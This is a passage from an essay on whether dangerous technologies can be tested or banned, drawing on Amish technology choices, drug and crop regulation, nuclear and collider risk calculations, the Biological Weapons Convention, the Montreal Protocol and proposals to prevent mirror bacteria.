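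Kelly also visited the workshop of a strict Mennonite family, whose church is related to the Amish. The family travels by horse and buggy and has no telephone, but it made precision parts for air-powered motors and kerosene stoves on a $400,000 computer-controlled milling machine. The 14-year-old daughter operated the machine.

The Amish restrict technology selectively, so they are a poor example for critics who fear a return to pre-industrial life and say that caution about some new technology would leave everyone living like the Amish. They give up a lot, including owning cars and most schooling after about age 14, and Ems adds that medicine is limited and women's roles are strictly enforced. Few outsiders would want such a life, but it isn't life before industry, when about half of all children died.

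### Would the method prevent a catastrophe?

The Amish did not design their method to prevent catastrophe, and their choices show it. They keep out television, which doesn't threaten lives, yet many of them are enthusiastic about genetically modified maize. The maize resists an insect that topples the stalks. Fallen stalks are hard work for farmers who harvest partly by hand, so the new seed saves them from having to buy large modern harvesters. Taleb and colleagues would apply the precautionary principle to such crops because of the risk of ruin, but these Amish farmers welcome the seed because it helps family farms. Amish discussion of chatbots is likewise about business and home life, whereas Ord worries about an AI with aims opposed to ours.

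A larger society could keep the procedure and change the test to whether a new technology might kill people on the scale of a civilisation. The procedure, however, depends on noticing harm. Gossip, debt and empty pews show up within a few years in a place where everybody knows everybody. But if a technology had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, people who watched it for fifty years would have a 99.5 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If they did see something, it would be too late to prevent the catastrophe by withdrawing the technology.

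Humanity as a whole also has no neighbours to learn from. The Amish can wait half a century because other people buy the early models and have the early accidents. If everyone waited, nobody would learn anything by waiting, unless some group agreed to try the technology first under supervision, which is roughly what formal approval systems arrange.

The Amish depend on the surrounding society for many goods and services. Other people drive the vans that take Amish men to work, run the hospitals and the telephone network, and make the diesel engines and fertiliser. During the Covid pandemic, some Amish communities in Pennsylvania worked with state health agencies to spread advice. The Amish also rely on others for defence. EBSCO's *Amish Culture* notes that they are exempt from any military draft, and they live in a country with one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals. If everyone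 else adopted the Amish restrictions, the Amish would lose their suppliers and have to change how they live.

Customers outside the church also influence what the Amish accept. According to Peaceful Societies' *Amish Adopt, but Question, Modern Technology* (2017), large families have run short of farmland, so more young people go into business, which draws them towards the internet. The churches want members to work for Amish firms close to home, but Amish carpentry shops couldn't compete with industrial ones by working by hand. The Daily Herald's *New technology is making us more like the Amish* gives this as a reason the Amish slowly accepted power tools. Ian Wengerd, who employs about 30 people in a metal-fabrication company, told German that he would have to close if he had only a fax machine and voicemail. Even people who care little about efficiency find it expensive to refuse a tool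 that their competitors use. A country deciding whether to refuse a weapon or a powerful AI would be under the same kind of pressure, with more at stake.

Amish churches also have means of persuasion that most societies lack. Members share a faith in which giving way to the group is a virtue. They join as adults, so those who dislike the rules can decline, and up to 15 per cent do. A church can excommunicate members who break their promises, and the others then shun them, which Ems says can be devastating. According to an article from Baylor University (2024), church members ask permission to buy a mobile phone, and most Americans would strongly dislike such oversight of their purchases.

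Even so, Ems repeatedly met people who owned a mobile phone although their church forbade it. One of her closest contacts, himself a minister, had a smartphone and a Facebook account. She doesn't regard this as hypocrisy, since members talk these choices over with their families and churches, and she may well be right about telephones. But Peaceful Societies (2007) reported that the bishops who disapproved of mobile phones didn't know who owned them. If a congregation of 30 households can't keep track of pocket-sized phones, a government will find it hard to keep track of dangerous objects that are just as small.

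Local variation causes a further difficulty. It does little harm if one district is stricter about telephones than the next, but one lax district would be enough to put everyone at risk from a technology that could start a pandemic from anywhere. If each of the 3,285 districts had a 99.9 per cent chance of refusing such a technology, and they decided independently, the chance that all of them refused would be under 4 per cent.

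Even if all the Amish did refuse, an engineered virus could still reach them through a hired driver or a customer. They are only about 1 in 20,000 of the world's people. They might cope better than their neighbours with a long power cut because they have stoves and pumps that don't need the grid, but they would eventually need deliveries of fuel. Refusing a technology can protect a community from the harm of using it, but not from the harm that users elsewhere can do to everyone. Preventing that second kind of harm would take something much closer to worldwide compliance.

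### People who want to borrow the method

Most writers who recommend the Amish approach have milder problems in mind. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Approach Technology Like the Amish*, wants individuals to decide what they value and judge their gadgets by those values. He leaves out the religion, which he says is often illiberal, and the group's role in deciding. That makes the method easy to adopt, but the businessman in Lancaster County warned against people deciding alone.

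Ethan Zuckerman, who studies the internet, wants to apply the Amish method to his own profession. In Prospect's *The Amish approach to AI* (2024), he describes trying NotebookLM, a Google program that answers questions from documents the user supplies. Its summary of his own research would have earned a graduate student a reasonably high grade. He worries that students who rely on it may never learn to read and synthesise for themselves, and that he might lose the ability too. So he asks whether scholars and writers could hold an "Amish-inspired conversation" about what they want from such tools and what they'd lose by using them. A university department could do this fairly well, since its members know each other and can see one another's work. The proposal has no bearing on catastrophe, and Zuckerman doesn't suggest that it does.

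The novelist Neal Stephenson named the general idea "Amistics" in *Seveneves* (2015). In the novel, the moon breaks up and meteors destroy all life on the Earth's surface. A few thousand people get into orbit, but only a handful of women survive, with a genetics laboratory that lets them have children. Five thousand years later, their descendants use the word for each culture's choice of which technologies to make part of its life. Stephenson adds that every culture makes such choices, often without noticing. No technology caused the novel's catastrophe, and the survivors needed a space station and advanced genetics, so a people who had refused both would have died.

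In *Why We Need Amistics for AI*, published in The New Atlantis, Brian Boyd proposes that families, congregations and other communities with shared values first decide what kind of life they want, and then which uses of AI would serve it. He also suggests building several AIs, each based on a single moral tradition, such as Orthodox Judaism or classical liberalism, instead of one meant to be wise for everyone. He admits that many decisions about AI fall to bodies too divided to make them, and says people will have to build communities where they are missing.

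Boyd dislikes arguments made on behalf of the whole human race, including one by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2023 Yudkowsky called for AI development to be shut down, arguing that otherwise everyone would die, "including children who did not choose this". Boyd replies that neither he nor his readers can shut it down, and that stating the problem this way keeps his own community from considering what it can do. His complaint is fair when the question is what a parent can do next week, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky. If Yudkowsky is right, the children of a congregation that rejected AI would die along with everyone else's.

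Boyd does ask for more than local choice on autonomous weapons, which he would ban entirely. He doubts that ordinary citizens can bring about a ban, so he wants them to press their representatives for less, such as an agreement that lets AI target tanks and planes but not people. He cites the restrictions on chemical weapons as a precedent. The major powers would have to accept such an agreement without sharing a faith or a way of life, and each would want a way to check that the others were complying.

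## Can each powerful technology be tested before it is allowed?

An Amish farmer can try out a new device before anyone has shown that it is safe, and his district judges it afterwards. Governments, by contrast, require a company to produce evidence before it can sell a drug. If every powerful technology had to pass a test like that, people would have to do without the ones that failed and wait a while for the ones that passed, but they would not have to give up modern life.

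### Medicines

In the United States, a company tests a new drug on animals, then on a few dozen volunteers to look for obvious harm, then on a few hundred patients, and finally on a few thousand. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the results and decides whether to approve the drug. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved. Estimates of the average cost of bringing a drug to market, including the cost of failed drugs, range from about $1 billion to more than $2.5 billion.

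The best-known example in favor of this system is thalidomide, a sedative that a West German company began selling in 1957. Doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women, and more than 10,000 babies were born with severe defects. The United States had only about 17 cases, mostly from samples given to doctors, because the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept refusing to approve the drug. She thought the evidence of safety was too weak, but she was worried about nerve damage and didn't know at first that the drug harmed embryos. If she had needed to prove the drug was dangerous before blocking it, she could hardly have prevented more birth defects there.

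In 1962 Congress began requiring companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the requirement had more than halved the number of new drugs each year and had done patients more harm than good. The number also fell in Britain, where the rules were looser, so the law probably wasn't the only cause.

The harm from delay is easier to see with Covid. Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine in January 2020 and the FDA authorised it that December, when about 1.7 million people had died of the disease by official counts. Earlier approval would have saved only some of them, since the factories weren't ready. Skipping the trials would also have been risky. In the 1960s researchers tried a vaccine against another respiratory virus, RSV, on a small group of infants. It made the disease worse, and two of the infants died.

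Trials still miss rare harms. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has only about a 26 per cent chance of including at least one case. Trials also miss some more common harms. The painkiller Vioxx was on sale for five years before its maker withdrew it in 2004, and a team led by an FDA scientist estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. That was a terrible failure, but far from a civilisation-scale catastrophe, because the drug endangered only the people who took it.

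### Genetically modified crops in the European Union

A plant can breed and spread, so the people who grow or eat it aren't the only ones at risk. Under the European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001), anyone who wants to release a genetically modified organism must first assess its risks, including delayed and cumulative ones. The authorities should consent only when they are satisfied that the release will be safe.

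Approval of genetically engineered crops is slow. Smart, Blum and Wesseler (2017), in *Trends in approval times for genetically engineered crops in the United States*, found that EU approvals between 1996 and 2015 took 1,763 days on average, nearly five years. American approvals from 1998 onwards took longer, averaging 2,467 days. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the American process begins with field trials and the European one with an application.

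In Europe, a political decision follows the scientific assessment, and governments often disagree however good the evidence is. In December 2025 the member states did not reach a qualified majority for or against four genetically modified crops, so the Commission had to decide, according to the European Commission's *Commission authorises and renews use of four safe genetically modified crops* (2025). The Commission allowed imports for ten years but no cultivation. Policy Options' *Is Canada's agricultural regulatory system competitive* (2017) reports that the chemical company BASF waited 13 years for approval of a potato and announced in 2012 that it was moving its plant science division to the United States. The seed industry estimates that authorising one engineered plant costs between €11 million and €16.7 million, according to Seed World's *Here's the Real Value Global Seed Testing Networks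 Deliver*. The industry has an interest in making this cost sound prohibitive, but it probably would be for a small firm.

As a result, European farmers grow very few engineered crops. The only one approved for cultivation is MON810, a maize that makes its own insecticide (Guerrero, 2025, *Spain*). France's food safety agency, ANSES, reports that MON810 covered about 70,000 hectares in 2024, nearly all in Spain. That is under 1 per cent of the EU's maize.

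The EU has loosened the rules for some plants. New genomic techniques let breeders change a plant's DNA at a chosen place, often without adding anything from another species. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the 2001 rules also covered these plants. A 2021 Commission study found that the rules could be disproportionate for them, and that no laboratory could tell some of the edits from natural mutations. Negotiators reached a provisional deal in December 2025, and Parliament and the member states adopted the law on 17 June 2026. It came into force a month later, but the old rules apply until 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission.

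The European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) creates two categories of such plants. A plant falls into category 1 if nature or ordinary breeding could also have produced it. For edits that add no gene from elsewhere, each change may delete any number of nucleotides, the letters of DNA, but may insert or replace at most 20. Breeders may make at most three such changes in any one protein-coding sequence, and at most 20 for each set of chromosomes. Once the authorities have verified that a plant qualifies, they treat it like any conventional one. Plants with more complex changes go into category 2 and still need a risk assessment and authorisation, as do plants edited to tolerate weedkillers or to produce a known insecticide.

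These limits measure how far a plant departs from what breeders could have made, so they track danger only indirectly. They are still an example of a threshold for negligible risk, which any workable form of precaution seems to need. Parliament passed the law by 431 votes to 201. The organic growers' objections reported in FoodIngredientsFirst's *NGT update* are mostly about patents, labelling and control of the seeds. If a category 1 plant did turn out badly, farmers could at least identify it, because seed bags must carry a label and a public database will list the varieties, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*.

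Modern life has carried on under both systems. Americans have made drug companies prove safety since before most of them were born, and they have more medicines than any earlier generation. Europeans have kept nearly all engineered crops out of their fields and still eat well, although they feed their animals partly on imported engineered crops. The systems are tolerable partly because regulators accept good evidence instead of demanding certainty, and partly because they cover only certain products; inventing the smartphone, for example, required no licence.

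### Finding out too late

The technology scholar David Collingridge explained in 1980 why people often fail to control a technology in time. While it is new, they can easily change or drop it, but they don't know what it will do. By the time they can see its effects, factories and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Writers on technology now call this the Collingridge dilemma.

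Chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930 because they don't burn and are hardly poisonous. For the same reasons, they would have passed any sensible safety test of the time. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, worked out that the gases destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. By then people all over the world had them in their refrigerators and spray cans. A larger trial in 1930 wouldn't have revealed the harm, because the damage depends on the total quantity released, and a few thousand refrigerators leak too little to have a detectable effect on the ozone layer.

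Collingridge recommended careful trial and error, in which people introduce technology in small steps, keep its design flexible, learn quickly, and avoid anything where a mistake would do unacceptable harm. The EU's directive has a similar "step by step" principle, under which a developer relaxes an organism's containment and enlarges its release only if the previous step went well.

Suppose a new product seriously harms one user in 1,000 within a year. A regulator lets 100 people use it, then 10,000, then a million. The first group will probably show no harm, but the second will produce about ten cases, and the regulator can stop there. Releasing it to a million people at once would have harmed about 1,000 of them. But if the harm took twenty years to appear and each stage lasted one year, a million people would be using the product before the first case appeared, so the stages wouldn't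 help. Each stage has to last longer than the harm takes to appear, and nobody can know how long that is for a harm they haven't thought of.

Staging also depends on being able to reverse each step. A farmer can plough up a field of maize, but nobody can recall a microbe that has spread through the soil. Time limits on consent help a little, because a company that wants to renew has to address any evidence that has emerged since. According to Applied Microbiology International, a proposal on engineered microorganisms would remove the time limit for them. That seems backwards, because they are among the hardest organisms to recall.

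Some technologies are easy to withdraw at first but dangerous to withdraw later. One example is stratospheric geoengineering, which cools the Earth by spraying particles high into the air to block some sunlight. The particles drop out within five or ten years, so a short trial would be easy to undo. But as Baum (2014) explains in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, greenhouse gases could keep building up during the spraying. If a war or a pandemic stopped it after several decades, temperatures would rise quickly towards the level they would have reached without it, while people were already struggling with the first disaster. Baum cites a risk of nuclear war of between 0.1 and 1 per cent a year, which comes to between 18 and 87 per cent over 200 years of spraying. People would learn almost nothing about this danger from a ten-year trial.

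### When the first failure could be the last

People can learn from a failure only if they survive it. During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, which would release more heat and make more nitrogen fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned. The physicists had to rely on calculation because a small experiment couldn't settle the question. A reaction that died out in cooler air might still spread in hotter air.

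They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that the hot air would radiate away. The losses were always larger, even when they assumed that nitrogen fused far more readily than seemed likely. Teller and two colleagues wrote this up in 1946, a year after the first atomic test, code-named Trinity. At the narrowest point, the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains, but no bomb then under consideration could have heated air to that temperature. Baum notes that they ended their report by calling "further work on the subject highly desirable". Governments have since set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions, one of them about 2,500 times as powerful as Trinity, without igniting the atmosphere.

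In March 1954, physicists from the same laboratory got a different calculation badly wrong. They expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to release about 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8, but it released 15. The fuel contained two forms of lithium, and they had assumed that the heavier one, lithium-7, would contribute almost nothing. In fact, it supplied much of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. The physicists' error was a factor of about 2.5, larger than the atmosphere calculation's narrowest margin of 1.6. This comparison isn't reassuring, though it is only a loose one because the two numbers measure different things.

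Particle colliders have raised the same problem more recently. Some physicists considered whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven, near New York, could create a "strangelet", a clump of exotic matter that might convert the Earth into more of itself. The main reassurance was that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. However, a collider's head-on collisions could leave slow-moving debris that has more time to react. An influential 1999 analysis allowed for this and put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation.

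Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in that argument when the collider had already been running for five years. The argument had overlooked that only survivors can look back, a bias that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues later tested for in humanity's own record. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument using the Earth's age. If planets were often destroyed, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. Their new limit on the risk was one in a trillion per year.

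### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

In that case the flaw turned out not to matter. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that people who rely on a safety calculation must allow for flaws that do. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument for safety is sound. An expert who reports a risk of one in a billion has estimated P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. People deciding whether to go ahead need P(X), the chance of catastrophe full stop:

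P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Suppose one argument in a thousand of this quality is flawed, and that a flawed argument leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The chance that the argument is sound and catastrophe happens anyway is just under one in a billion. The chance that the argument is flawed and catastrophe happens is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

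A more reassuring report would make almost no difference. Physicists never published odds for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the larger machine near Geneva, but one of them mentioned a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Put that into the formula in place of one in a billion and the answer is still one in a million. The other two numbers matter far more:

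| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of catastrophe if it is | Total, when the report claims 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | about 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 500 million |

The true rate of flawed arguments may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if they checked all of them as closely as the leading journals do. Hospital staff get the dose wrong 1 or 2 per cent of the time. The 1999 strangelet analysis had about 30 steps, and if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent. An argument can also fail because its model or underlying theory is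 incomplete. At Castle Bravo, the physicists understood the theory but left a reaction out of their model. When Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old, the theory itself was incomplete, because nobody had yet discovered radioactivity.

The chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed is much harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues work backwards from a limit people might accept, such as 1,000 expected deaths. Destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive, so the total risk would have to stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one safety argument in 10,000 were flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it overly bold to assume so low a chance without further argument.

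This may be too severe on the physicists. Most mistakes in an argument leave its conclusion true, as in the strangelet case. It is also hard to see why a mistake about, say, how strangelets slow down in magnetic fields should leave anything like a 1 in 1,000 chance that the Earth will be destroyed. But that is a judgement about physics, which somebody has to defend with more than a very small number at the end of a report.

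Ord and colleagues argue that the formula would not forbid everything. Nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world, but nobody can rule out that *not* dropping it will either, and with no plausible mechanism on either side, the two possibilities cancel out. They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there were a 90 per cent chance that they were wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10 per cent would raise the overall estimate to about one in 10 million.

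Using several independent arguments can greatly reduce the danger of a flaw. If two arguments for safety each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be 1 in a million. The 2008 safety study for the LHC was built this way. Several physical theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made charged ones that got stuck in the Earth without destroying it. If they were both stable and neutral, either they would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last, or similar ones would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The three arguments share some physics, so they aren't fully independent, but a critic has to refute all of them. Ord and colleagues also suggest appointing a "red team"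 whose job is to show that the danger is real. Teller's group had no such outside critics, because the bomb was secret.

### Which technologies pose this problem?

Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, sorts technologies by whether they pose what he calls a great downside dilemma. A technology poses this dilemma if its success would greatly improve human life but its failure could end civilisation.

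| Technology | Does Baum think it poses the dilemma? | What could a trial show? |
|---|---|---|
| The first atomic test | Yes, in 1945 | Nothing short of the real explosion could settle it |
| Messages to extraterrestrials | Yes | No reply to the 1974 Arecibo message can arrive for about 50,000 years |
| Stratospheric geoengineering | Yes | Side effects, but not a sudden halt decades later |
| Artificial general intelligence | Yes | How weaker systems behave |
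| Bicycles, solar power, efficient buildings | No | Ordinary faults |
| Fusion power | No | Ordinary faults |

He also thinks space colonisation passes, and it might even protect people against a disaster on Earth. In his view, a technology with faults can still pass if it doesn't noticeably raise the risk of catastrophe. Someone might use a fusion reactor to help make material for nuclear weapons, for instance, but that would be harder than with today's reactors.

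For technologies that fail this test, his advice is less settled. He compares the choice to playing Russian roulette for a million dollars, which a comfortable person would refuse and a desperate one might accept. He suggests that people may do best to give up geoengineering, however painful global warming becomes and however unlikely a sudden halt to it is. That goes too far because, as he acknowledges, very severe warming might also bring down civilisation. Taleb and colleagues can't treat every chance of ruin as infinitely bad for the same reason.

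The original dilemma remains strongest for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of subjects. Developers can test each system before they build a stronger one, but good behaviour in a weak system doesn't prove that a strong one will behave well, just as a small explosion couldn't have settled the question about the atmosphere. Nobody has statistics on how often such systems destroy civilisations, either. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares this with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large trials to go on when they warned against the launch that killed its crew. It argues that people often have to decide on rough expert judgements like these. Baum adds that an AI needs no exotic material, only a powerful enough computer. He asks whether people would give up much of their computing to be safe, a modern form of von Neumann's inseparability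 claim.

Outside such cases, testing removes most of the pressure to give up modern life. A cautious society can keep its bicycles, antibiotics and gene-edited wheat, because it can learn of their faults while the damage is still small. It cannot do this when the first serious failure might be the catastrophe. Testing also doesn't help with existing nuclear arsenals, because they are dangerous even when they work as designed.

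Testing also does little to prevent deliberate misuse. A trial of the cheap method for building viruses could show how well it worked, but not whether anyone would later use it to start a pandemic.

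## Can the most dangerous technologies be banned one at a time?

When testing can't show that a technology is safe, people can still refuse that one technology and keep the others. The best-known proposal of this kind came from Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay in *Wired* magazine, Joy (2000) warned about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building things on the scale of atoms). Their products might copy themselves, and a small group might be able to make them with little more than knowledge, which spreads more easily than the refined uranium needed for a nuclear bomb. Joy wanted people to relinquish the most dangerous technologies by limiting "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

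He didn't want a return to the past. He wrote admiringly of his grandmother, a nurse who opposed the overuse of antibiotics but had seen new treatments help her diabetic husband. His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons. Creating them would have taken enormous effort, but other countries and terrorists could then have copied them easily, which would have increased the threats to the United States.

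Joy also admitted the main difficulty with his proposal. Nuclear technology divides fairly well into civilian and military uses, and instruments can detect a bomb test. But his three technologies "do not divide clearly into commercial and military uses", and companies were pursuing them for profit. Inspectors would need access on an unprecedented scale, which would compromise some privacy and trade secrets. Joy's concern is close to von Neumann's inseparability claim, though he thought a ban could work anyway.

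### How narrow does a ban have to be?

The inventor Ray Kurzweil had helped to alarm Joy, and he agreed that the dangers were real. In his reply, *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000), he asked how much technology people should give up. Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who killed three people with homemade bombs, wanted them to give up all modern technology. Joy, as Kurzweil read him, would give up broad fields such as nanotechnology. Kurzweil would accept only "fine-grained" relinquishment, meaning a ban on particular dangerous products.

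He thought a ban on a whole field such as nanotechnology would fail because engineers in many industries are trying to make things smaller, each for their own reasons. A ban would drive the work underground and leave the expertise to terrorists and other irresponsible people. It would also mean telling cancer patients that nobody would develop their treatments because somebody might misuse the same methods.

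Kurzweil cited an example of a narrow rule, a proposed guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, against building machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. Engineers could also leave the copying instructions out of each machine, so that it had to request them from a central computer that could block the request. He noted that this safeguard is impossible in biology, since living cells carry their own instructions.

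Kurzweil's position is less inconsistent than it first looks, because people can separate products even when they can't separate the knowledge behind them. He quoted with approval Kaczynski's claim that nobody can keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad, because medicine depends on chemistry, physics, computer science and much else. If that were strictly true, narrow bans would fail too. But a country can ban nerve gas and still keep the chemists its hospitals need. Those chemists could still work out how to make it, so the ban is more useful against armies, which need factories and stockpiles, than against one murderous person with the right training.

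More than 25 years later, nobody has built the self-copying machines that worried both men. Meanwhile, nanotechnology has produced the tiny fat particles that carry Covid vaccines into cells. A ban on the whole field in 2000 might have deprived the world of those vaccines without preventing anything. This supports Kurzweil's position, although nobody has built the machines probably because they are very hard to build, rather than because engineers followed a guideline.

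Max More, who later proposed the proactionary principle, called global relinquishment "obviously unrealistic" in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), because Joy's proposal required everyone in the world to hold back. This objection is stronger for some dangers than for others. A country that declines to invent a weapon others would copy reduces the danger even if it acts alone, but a ban on a microbe that could spread everywhere from one laboratory works only if everyone complies.

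### Four older restrictions

At first glance, Japan seems to have given up guns. Portuguese traders brought them in 1543, and Japanese smiths soon made them in large numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin argued that the country then went back to the sword. The Tokugawa government, which had unified Japan, gathered the gunsmiths together, required a licence for each order and bought fewer guns over time. Samurai disliked a weapon that let a farmer kill a trained swordsman. By Perrin's account, the retreat from guns lasted until American warships arrived in 1853, and the Japanese kept improving other technologies in the meantime.

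Historians doubt much of this story. The government restricted guns but never abolished them. Lords kept arsenals, samurai schools taught gunnery, and the historian David Howell describes how farmers used guns to scare boar and deer off their crops. Demand fell largely because the civil wars had ended. A government can evidently let a weapon stagnate for two centuries when it faces no serious enemy, but Japan rearmed quickly once it faced one.

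The biologists who paused some genetic engineering in the 1970s gave up much less, for a much shorter time. They had learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new toxins or adding DNA from tumour viruses. As far as anyone knows, all their colleagues complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules that required stronger containment for riskier work. They kept a few experiments off limits, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

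The full pause had lasted seven months. The American government turned the rules into official guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them a few years later, when the accidents people feared hadn't happened. By then researchers had used the technique to make human insulin. The pause was easy to keep because few laboratories could do the work, the leaders of the field had asked for it themselves, and everyone expected to start again soon.

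The ban on biological weapons has lasted far longer. President Nixon renounced the weapons in 1969, a decision Joy called "a shining example of relinquishment", and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 extended the ban to every country that joined. It forbids germs and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification, so laboratories can still make vaccines. The Soviet Union signed the convention too, but violated it by secretly building the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths the authorities blamed on bad meat. President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992, 17 years after the convention came into force.

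The convention had no inspectors, and a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines can look much like one that grows them for weapons. Negotiators worked for years on a system of inspections, until the United States rejected their draft in 2001. The convention still seems better than nothing, since no government now admits to having biological weapons and armies don't train to use them. But the Soviet scientists worked on smallpox and plague, so one country's cheating preserved much of the danger.

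Governments did much better with chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants that destroy ozone. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987 they agreed at first only to halve production, then tightened the limits as the evidence and the substitutes improved. Rich countries had ended nearly all production by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010, with help from a fund the rich countries paid for. Members couldn't trade the chemicals with countries outside the agreement, which gave those countries a reason to join, and eventually every country did. People still had refrigerators, and asthma patients could use inhalers containing the chemicals until new ones were ready.

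Only a few companies made the ozone-depleting gases, and DuPont, the largest, expected to sell the substitutes. Cheating also leaves traces in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising for about five years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. This violation delayed the ozone layer's recovery slightly, but a similar violation of a ban on a self-spreading organism might cause an irreversible catastrophe.

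### Mirror life

Scientists are now trying to prevent the creation of one such organism, the mirror bacterium. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed sugars and its proteins from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems and the viruses that prey on bacteria both recognise microbes by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to stop it.

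In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*. A 299-page technical report accompanied it, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. The scientists estimated that the ability to make a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. Several of them had once hoped to create mirror organisms. Kate Adamala, for example, had been one of the four leaders of a major American research grant for mirror cells, according to Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*.

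The scientists argued that nobody should make mirror organisms, even ones with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence showed that they wouldn't be unusually dangerous. They asked funders not to pay for such work, and so far the moratorium has held. They wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue under supervision, however, because these break down slowly in the body and could make good medicines, according to UNIAN's *"Дзеркальні бактерії" можуть наражати на небезпеку все життя на Землі*.

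That is weak evidence, since it has lasted less than two years and nobody could have made the organism in that time. The danger is also uncertain. The Straits Times notes that a mirror bacterium would start at a disadvantage because it could use fewer nutrients. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни* reports that British scientific advisers have pointed out that its reversed molecules might also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells. But the danger doesn't have to be settled before a ban, because people would lose so little by it.

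Scientists and policy specialists have since proposed more formal restrictions, but governments are still well short of an international ban. In July 2026 the research organisation RAND published a strategy for preventing mirror life, which Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises. RAND wants governments to act before anyone makes the first organism, because containment might be impossible afterwards, and wants the United States to work with China from the start. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers also issued a warning this year, and specialists met in Singapore on 28 September. RBC-Ukraine's *Дзеркальне життя* reports that American government documents now mention mirror organisms and that the White House may be preparing restrictions.

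The hardest part of banning mirror life may be deciding how much the ban should cover. Cells build proteins with ribosomes, and a mirror ribosome could help chemists make mirror proteins for medicine, but it would also be a direct step towards a mirror cell. If the ban covers only complete organisms, laboratories could still make most of the parts. If it covers ribosomes, patients might wait longer for some drugs. Useful and dangerous techniques are close together here, as von Neumann argued, but giving up a few of the useful ones would still leave nearly all of medicine intact.

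Whether scientists accept a ban may also depend on how much they have invested in the work. The microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall concluded in June 2026 that making mirror organisms fails their test for dangerous research. To pass, the work must meet a serious need, suitable experts must have weighed its risks, and researchers must be able to minimise them. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson agrees, but objects in *More tedium to call out* that both men have supported experiments that make dangerous viruses more dangerous, which he thinks fail the same test. He is a committed opponent of those experiments, but scientists probably do find it easier to give up an organism nobody has made than work that already supports laboratories and careers.

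### Technologies people declined to pursue

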